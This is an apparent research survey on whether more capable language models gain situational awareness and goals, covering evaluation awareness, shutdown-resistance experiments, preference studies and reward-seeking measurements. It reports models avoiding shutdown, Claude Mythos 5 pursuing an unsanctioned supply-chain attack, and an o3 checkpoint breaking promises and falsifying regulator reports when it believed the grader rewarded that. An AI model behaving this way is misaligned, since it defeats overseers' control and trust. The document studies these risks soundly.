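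A low rate is not reassuring either. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had come to depend on it. Nobody, including the model, had mentioned grading, but the tool's translation described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". Such translations can be wrong, but they suggest that counts of what models say miss some of their awareness.

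The same card reports how often the model reasoned about a grader during reinforcement learning, excluding tasks whose prompts mentioned one. The model already did so in most long programming tasks at the start of this stage, and the rate hardly rose afterwards, so most of the habit probably came from earlier training. In tasks meant to teach good behaviour, where awareness of a grader would be more worrying, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

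It is hard to know how much this awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic described the effects in Sonnet 5 as modest. In October 2026, UK AISI published its analysis of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other programs depend on). Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 in a simulation of the incident. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may have acted differently partly because they recognised the test.

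Nayan and colleagues tried to isolate such effects by adding a line to harmful requests. On average, 35 open models complied with 18% of the original requests. They complied with 13% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12% when it stated that the situation was real. Compliance therefore doesn't fall simply because models are told they are being tested, since telling them that the situation is real can have much the same effect.

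### Skill, text about AI, or post-training

General skill seems to be necessary for some kinds of awareness. The smallest models classified conversations little better than chance, and larger ones seem to use subtler clues. But skill alone predicts awareness poorly. General knowledge only partly explained scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, and some large models did worse than small ones from the same family.

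Text about AI gives a model facts it could hardly work out otherwise, such as what a benchmark looks like or what dropout is. The Pangolin experiment shows that models can act on such facts. But none of these studies varied the amount of text about AI in pre-training, so they can't show how much it contributes. Retraining the model without that text would be a more direct test.

Post-training is the best-supported cause of greater situational awareness, at least in open models. It improved scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset without improving general knowledge, and it raised the AUROC in Nayan and colleagues' study by 0.05 to 0.17. If AUROC rises by 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, a model would have to be roughly 5 to 270 times larger to get the same improvement from size alone. One likely reason is that post-training teaches a model that it is an AI assistant, so it can apply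 what it has learned about AI assistants to itself.

Another possible reason is that post-training makes models better at answering questions, which helps them express information they already had. Manek's probes found more information in most of the models than their answers revealed, and the Olmo base model could already locate disturbances in its activations. Post-training also exposes models to many tasks that look like tests, which may teach them about the format of tests rather than about themselves. Most likely, pre-training provides much of the information, post-training teaches the model to apply it, and size and skill determine how subtle a clue the model can use.

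If so, the default claim looks weaker for situational awareness in general-purpose assistants, since ordinary training already gives them some of it without anyone intending it. The causes are harder to separate in the leading models because developers change all of them at once. Mythos 5.1 is more skilled than its predecessors and has had its own post-training. Its training data also runs to June 2026, by which time researchers had published many papers on how models recognise tests.

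## Do more capable models behave more as if they had goals?

The effect of capability on goal-directedness is harder to measure than its effect on situational awareness, because a model may fail at a task for lack of skill rather than persistence, or succeed simply because it found the task easy. Researchers have tried several ways of separating skill from persistence, and their results conflict.

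### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They assume that a system is trying to maximise a certain utility, predict its choices on that assumption, and calculate how much better those predictions are than guessing.

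Their simplest example is a mouse that starts between two squares, one of which has cheese on it. The mouse knows which one, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To allow for mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole range of imaginary cheese-seekers, from one that moves at random to one that never misses, and use whichever predicts the mouse best. Here that is a cheese-seeker that also succeeds 80% of the time. The score is

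average of ln(predicted probability of the move the mouse made) − ln(1/2),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1/2 is the probability that a guess would give to either move. The average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and ln(1/2) is about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

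Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. When they enlarged the target area, even an agent that made the best possible choices got a lower score, because many other behaviours would also have reached the target.

The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. If they count a system's own actions as outcomes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed, like Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend looking at effects on the world, and they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. But if researchers overlook the outcome a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. The score may also be impractical to calculate for large systems. The method makes the concept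 precise, but nobody has used it to compare language models of different sizes.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result).

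Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, and a model that made full use of its measuring skill would reach 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill allows.

The models worked with three to five simulated blocks. In one task they built the tallest two-block tower they could, using a measuring tool whose readings varied slightly, so repeated measurements improved the estimate. In another they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version they also had to build the towers while some of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared. The last task combined all of this.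 Everitt and colleagues also tested each ability separately and simulated how well a model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in isolation.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did comparatively well. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they were no better than the others when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores.

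The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues recorded how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full abilities.

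A model's skill at the separate parts of the task was only weakly related to its goal-directedness, so these results don't support the view that goal-directedness simply rises with capability. But the study covers one toy setting and leaves out reasoning models, because they kept inventing the environment's replies. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and a model might stop measuring early because its training had rewarded short answers.

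### Wrong moves on a blurred map

A model may also make a bad move because it has a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tested this in their maze experiment, where GPT-OSS-20B did equally well in rotated mazes but often headed for a useless key. They used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map, with about 70% to 75% of the squares correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been good ones on the reconstructed map. Some of that agreement is probably chance, since two of the four directions in an open maze often lead towards the goal. Still, many of the model's errors seem to come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to head for the goal.

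The key had a stronger effect when collecting it didn't make the route longer. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same mazes without the key.

The evidence for internal plans is weaker beyond the next few moves. After the model had written out its reasoning, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a guess. The best probe predicted the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, although guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The accuracy of reading the map from the model fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall layout to its next step.

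To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it gave its answer. Replacing every layer is close to showing the model a different maze, so the result doesn't establish that the reconstructed map guides the model. The Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues changed its route when they altered its internal plan, so the evidence for an internally represented goal is stronger for that agent than for this language model.

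### Whether anyone can establish which goal a system has

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither kind of evidence can settle the question. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. Something the agent pursues only as a means can therefore look like its final goal.

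Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily reveal its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. A system may also reach a goal it doesn't fully represent, like a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

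They accept that such measurements can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. In practice, an observer only needs to distinguish between goals that would lead to different behaviour in situations that matter. Replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge would show whether the mouse was after cheese or yellow things, and the useless key in the maze was the same kind of test. The experiment with 1,000 networks is also less discouraging than it sounds, because its classifier had to compare the raw weights of separately trained networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues studied the activity of one network as it ran.

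But no set of tests can cover every situation, so a model could pass them all and still have a goal that differs from the intended one in situations nobody thought to test.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

A model with a wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, while a model with no stable goal should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how models fail. They divided a model's error into two parts:

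error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its average squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the model that always answers 13 and 1 for the model that alternates.

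They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

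As Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps. They therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

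That conclusion goes further than the measurements, because the incoherent share of error can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, variance makes up 40% of its error. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, the share is 67%, but its answers are less scattered and its total error is 3 instead of 10. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, so the finding about hard questions concerns only the mistakes that remained.

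The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues don't think training had taught the models to aim for different ones. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how often models acquire a wrong goal. They worry that consistent bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the training objective badly.

Scattered errors are also easier to correct than systematic ones. Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but leaves bias unchanged. An agent often can't repeat an action in the real world, but a programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and undo the change. This may help explain how agents now finish long software tasks despite the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found.

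### Preferences that fit a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much more order in what models say they prefer. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's answers, giving each outcome an average utility and a variance to allow for some inconsistency. If one outcome averages 2 and another averages 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

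This description fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with a quarter if choices were random. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models were also more averse to future changes in their values, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show models actively resist such changes.

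Later work partly supports the link between coherence and capability. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. However, some models strongly favoured options in a certain position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks. The second figure is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because choosing by position is also a form of incoherence. That is reasonable, but it means that part of the trend comes from weaker models choosing by position rather than from stronger models having more definite values.

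### Preferences that do not motivate

A consistent ranking doesn't make a system goal-directed unless the ranking affects what the system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it does in seven models whose rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked that outcome highly for some entries and low for others.

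A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which prize was offered. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The seven models that wrote the entries could have done better, since urging them to make an effort produced the better entry in 77% of comparisons. They also wrote worse entries when the prize would fund something harmful. They may not have believed that their effort would affect the outcome, and they did not include the leading models of the time. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating a model's ranking of outcomes as a set of goals.

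The rankings also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated ten lives in one country as equal to one in another, a shift of that size would change the ten to about 25 or about 4.

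In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare countries on matters such as culture and democracy. Changing the context significantly altered the rankings in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 15 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. More capable models may therefore be both more consistent within one context and more responsive to a change of context. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that a language model resembles an author, since a better author would write each character more consistently and make the characters more distinct.

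### Models that keep working when told to stop

Experiments on shutdown come closer to the behaviour that worries safety researchers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models had to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would lead to their shutdown. The three models Thorstad describes as the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

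Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and disappeared in GPT-5. It remained at 72% in Grok 4, and fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, they should have resisted more. Their resistance therefore looks more like persistence at an assigned task under unclear instructions than self-preservation, although a model might also comply because it suspects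 a test.

Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task with no serious harm at stake, so it provides little evidence about whether a future system would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. That is a fair limit, but a model that needs an unusually forceful instruction before it stops could still be dangerous.

The October 2026 reports by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic describe agents that overstepped restrictions while pursuing assigned tasks, including Claude Mythos 5 in the unsanctioned supply-chain attack. An agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, even if someone else chose its goal. Greater capability doesn't always make this worse. The more capable Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, though it may have recognised that it was being tested.

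### What models do without a task

Researchers can test whether a goal belongs to the model or to the task by changing the task, as Christiano suggested, or by removing it. An agent that oversteps restrictions only to finish its current job should stop when the job ends. If it kept working towards the same outcome across unrelated jobs, or with no job at all, that would be much better evidence that it had a goal of its own.

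Wang and colleagues ran a mild version of this test by giving models "free time", with a few tools, up to ten turns and no set task. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used their tools more and kept going longer, while weaker ones often got confused and stopped early.

The models also had preferences about assigned work that their developers had no obvious reason to teach them. They avoided longer versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than longer versions of creative tasks, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Such an aversion could affect how well a model does its job, but it isn't a plan to bring about a particular outcome.

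In sessions of ten turns, the more capable models showed more initiative but also moved between more topics, which one would not expect from a system with a single goal of its own. Ten turns are too few to rule out longer-term aims.

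## Which kinds of training produce goals?

If a model has an aim that persists across tasks, some part of its training must have produced it. Developers train language models to predict text, to imitate good examples and to earn high scores, and these methods may not be equally likely to produce goals. They are hard to compare fairly because a leading model goes through all three and becomes more capable along the way. The most useful evidence comes from copies of one model that differ only in their later training.

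### Why a predictor has no favourite ending

In pre-training, the model gives each possible next word a probability. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word. Suppose the police catch the thief in 70% of stories with a certain opening. A model that gives this ending a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model biased towards this ending, which gives it 0.9, has an average penalty of 0.76. Any preference about how the story ends increases the average penalty, so training pushes the model towards the true frequency.

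This is the main reason for the simulator view, which a writer known as janus set out in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. On this view, a base model can continue text by a saint or a swindler without sharing either one's aims, much as the author in Marks and colleagues' comparison can write characters with opposite ambitions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the later stages of training in similar terms: instruction tuning narrows the many possible writers to one assistant character, and reinforcement learning can then make that character drift.

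A base model can still be dangerous if it writes as a determined swindler and a scaffold carries out the swindler's decisions. But the swindler's aim comes from the text the model is continuing. Training a model to predict text seems to make it able to pursue many goals without committing it to any of them.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Predictors can also learn to look ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

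The model chose the words of the second line to reach a particular ending. Before it had written any of that line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this spoiled the rhyme.

Learning to predict text can teach a network to work out rhymes early. Poets choose rhymes in advance, so a network that has worked out the likely rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. But the text is fixed during pre-training, so the network can't improve its score by steering a poem towards a rhyme that is easier to predict. It begins to steer only when developers have it generate text, with each word it writes fed back in as input.

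The plan in this experiment also extended only to the end of the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the result doesn't show how much of its planning came from training on prediction alone.

### What a predictor loses when it learns to act

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. These versions were better at writing long, coherent answers but worse at predicting how ordinary documents continue.

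When these versions answered the same prompt several times, the same phrases appeared repeatedly across the answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the phrases act as an implicit blueprint, which guides a long answer but leaves too little probability for documents that don't fit it.

Training a model to write can make it worse at predicting text. Suppose ten openings for a letter are equally common. The best predictor gives each a probability of 10%, for an average penalty (log loss) of 2.3. A writer needs only one good opening, so training a model to write may lead it to favour one. If it gives that opening 91% and the others 1% each, its average penalty as a predictor rises to about 4.2.

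The models in each pair have the same size and pre-training, so the difference between them must come from the later training. Preferring one way of answering is very different from having a goal about the world. Still, a system that pursues a goal has to commit to some actions over others, and pre-training penalises a model for doing that when the text could continue in several ways.

### Does it matter which property forms first?

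Some people worry that a model could behave well in training solely to protect a hidden long-term goal. According to an argument from 2023, the chance of this is below 1% for society-transforming AI built with roughly the methods of that time. Such a model would need a goal, a time horizon beyond the current training episode, an understanding of what its developers want, and situational awareness. The low estimate rests on the claim that these properties are unlikely to form in the order that would produce such a model.

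A language model's training begins with pre-training, which scores each predicted word separately, so the model gains nothing by making one prediction worse to improve a later one. Knowing that it is a model in training also rarely helps it predict a web page. A long-term goal and situational awareness would help it deceive its developers only if it had both. But training adjusts the weights in small steps that each have to improve performance straight away, so it has no obvious way to produce both.

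By the time fine-tuning begins, the model already has concepts such as following instructions and behaving ethically. If it understands what its developers want before it has strong goals, training can direct it towards that concept. The danger is that another goal, such as making paperclips, forms first, because the model could then learn what its developers want and use this knowledge to pretend to share their aims.

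The part about long-term goals fits what is known about prediction fairly well, but the part about situational awareness is much less plausible now. The web now contains a great deal of text about language models, including conversations with them, and knowing about AI helps a model predict that text. Post-training then teaches models to apply some of that knowledge to themselves.

A more serious objection is that a model can understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model may also understand how its answers are scored. Whenever the scoring differs from the developers' intentions, training favours a model that follows the score. The 2023 argument explicitly excluded models that aim directly at reward, so it could be right about hidden long-term goals and still leave out a more likely problem.

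In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training history shapes agents' goals. They tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each made up of one or more tasks in sequence, in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that conspicuous features drove how the agents generalised. This suggests a further reason for caution, since a model may have a concept but base its goal on a different one.

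### Copying people and their drives

Imitation learning uses much the same mathematics as text prediction, but the data is behaviour that developers want the system to copy, such as a programmer's edits. In *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that people very rarely try to wipe out humanity, so an accurate imitator of people should very rarely try either. They also reply to six arguments against this view, most of which involve part of the imitator taking control of the system's behaviour to pursue goals of its own.

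Training an imitator to predict a person's actions accurately offers some protection, because it penalises giving probability to actions the person never takes. If the imitator always gives such an action a 10% chance, at most 90% is left for what the person really does. This adds at least 0.105 to the average penalty, and training will tend to remove the error. But if the error arises in only one situation in a million, it adds about a ten-millionth, which is probably too little for training to correct reliably. The protection is therefore weakest in rare situations, which could include those where a mistake matters most.

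A more immediate worry is that imitating people's behaviour also copies their motives. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that human-like desires and habits come with human-like behaviour because they underlie it. An accurate imitator of an ambitious employee would seek promotion and might object to being replaced. Imitation can thus produce goal-directed behaviour without any reward.

Byrnes thinks this is mostly good news for today's models, because people who are kind in ordinary writing are rarely planning a betrayal. But a model may not react to an unfamiliar situation as a person would. Byrnes mentions the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Human drives could also have worse effects in a system that works faster than any person or runs as thousands of copies.

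A model can learn a skill by imitation without also learning persistence. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned an engine's judgements but sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions, whereas Leela's network, trained on the results of an earlier model's searches, learned to look ahead. This may be because an imitator picks up whatever planning helps it predict its teacher's choices.

### How reward strengthens a general habit

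Reinforcement learning can strengthen tendencies nobody intended, as long as the grader (the process that scores the model's actions) gives them high scores.

Suppose a model normally handles each task with a habit specific to that task, which scores 0.5 on average. In 1% of attempts, it instead works out what the grader probably rewards and does that, which scores 0.6. In a simple model of selection, each round of training multiplies the odds of reasoning about the grader by the ratio of the two scores, which starts at 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each round on a task also adds 0.02 to the score of that task's habit, since the habit improves with practice.

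If all 30 rounds of training use the same task, the habit catches up after five rounds. By then, reasoning about the grader has risen to only about 1.7% of attempts, and it then declines almost to zero.

If the 30 rounds are instead spread over 30 different tasks, each habit gets only one round of practice, but grader-reasoning is useful in every round. If what the model learns about grader-reasoning carries over fully between tasks, the odds of using it grow by a factor of 1.2³⁰, or about 237, and the model uses it in 71% of attempts. If nothing carries over, the model uses it in only about 1.2% of attempts on each task. Any strategy that works on many tasks would benefit in the same way, including a harmless one such as checking one's answers.

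*Physics of RL* presents a fuller model in which both strategies improve with practice and learning carries over more between similar tasks. In its simulations, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. This result depends on assumptions that nobody has established for real AI models, including that reward-seeking scores better on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. The paper's model also assumes that learning one strategy doesn't help with the other, which is probably wrong.

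In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier expected varied tasks to favour internal search for a similar reason.

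The result also depends on how common grader-reasoning is at the start. If it began in one attempt in 10,000 rather than one in 100, the same 30 varied rounds would raise it to only about 2%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates this kind of effect, in which training reinforces tendencies more when they are already common. Earlier training could therefore make later reward-seeking more or less likely by changing which tendencies are common beforehand.

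Reward need not become a model's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that if reward always became the learner's goal, a person's learning could force them to become a drug addict. But someone who never tries a drug never experiences the reward that would reinforce taking it. Similarly, if a model never reasons about its grader in training, reward cannot strengthen that reasoning.

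Even so, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural outcome, because it is a simple goal that earns high scores without unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The same properties make a range of related motives plausible, so a test for reward-seeking alone could miss some of them.

Reward can also produce planning in systems that have no human text to imitate. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to explore, remember patches of food and survive in a simulated world. The agents learned to plan implicitly, much as Bush and colleagues' agent did in Sokoban.

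### Measuring whether a model aims at its grader

A model that scores well by cheating isn't necessarily seeking reward. A well-known boat-racing program went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward hacking without reward-seeking, because the program took unintended actions that scored well but had no concept of what was producing the reward. A model can also seek reward without cheating. It might notice that it could rig its tests, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and do the job properly for the sake of the score.

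When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as users, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more closely both copies followed the preference their documents gave the grader, the more reward-seeking the model was.

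The documents had to describe authorities with conflicting preferences because, if they had covered only the grader's, a helpful model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

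Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints (saved copies) from a run of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers trained 36 versions of each, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two arrangements of preferences. The authorities included the grader, users, leadership and an invented EU law.

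Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, while results in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, since better absorption should have increased the influence of the other authorities too. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

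In a test with more at stake, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
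|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded about doubled the odds that it would break a promise at the early checkpoint, and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded.

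The late checkpoint's behaviour comes closer to a goal of the model's own than anything in the shutdown experiments, because it followed the grader across different tasks and against its developers' wishes, without being prompted to. But the method can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results are also weak evidence about the released o3, which had safety training.

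Reward-seeking requires some situational awareness, since a model can't try to satisfy a grader without knowing that graders exist. The model can still be wrong about what a grader will reward. OpenAI describes a model that may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, even a dangerous one.

### Where the effect appeared and where it did not

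The o3 checkpoints became more capable during training, so they can't show whether capability or reward was responsible. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of two versions of gpt-oss-120b is more helpful. Outside researchers had trained one version to cheat for reward. The models could write code with loops or in a more compact style. Swapping the preferences for these styles changed how often the original followed the grader's choice by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat.

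The two versions are the same size and had the same pre-training, so general capability probably doesn't explain the difference. But training a model to cheat is rather extreme. For Kimi K2.5, a larger model from a Chinese company, the same comparison gave 2 points before such training and 15 afterwards. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how reward-seeking a model is, but these two models differ in too many other ways for us to tell what does.

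*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. The project was small, and Olmo probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so this doesn't refute the original result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning with automatic checks isn't always enough to produce reward-seeking.

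### How much reward can change a pre-trained model

Byrnes argues that pre-training is safer than reinforcement learning because the two use observations of people differently. If you see Ahmed queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives you no reason to queue unless you already want some. Byrnes thinks a system that learned only from reward would likewise treat human kindness as a fact about how people behave. A language model acquires the behaviour itself, because it outputs what it has learned to predict.

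On this account, training on human preferences removes much of the rude or incoherent behaviour left over from pre-training. But it can't select for lasting kindness over kindness that would end as soon as betrayal became worthwhile. Training on success at tasks then favours whatever works, which can include lying and cheating.

Byrnes uses a made-up example to show how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. A model's chance of writing a certain difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Pre-training doubles the chance about 156 times, and the later stages combined double it about 8 times. Byrnes therefore sees post-training mainly as a way of favouring some patterns from pre-training over others.

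This is a reasonable account of where skill comes from, but it is less reassuring about goals. Many of those 156 doublings come from learning to write coherent mathematics at all. Eight doublings would be enough to make a tendency that appears in one response in 256 appear in nearly every response. Post-training could therefore contribute little of a model's skill and still determine which of many possible aims guides its behaviour.

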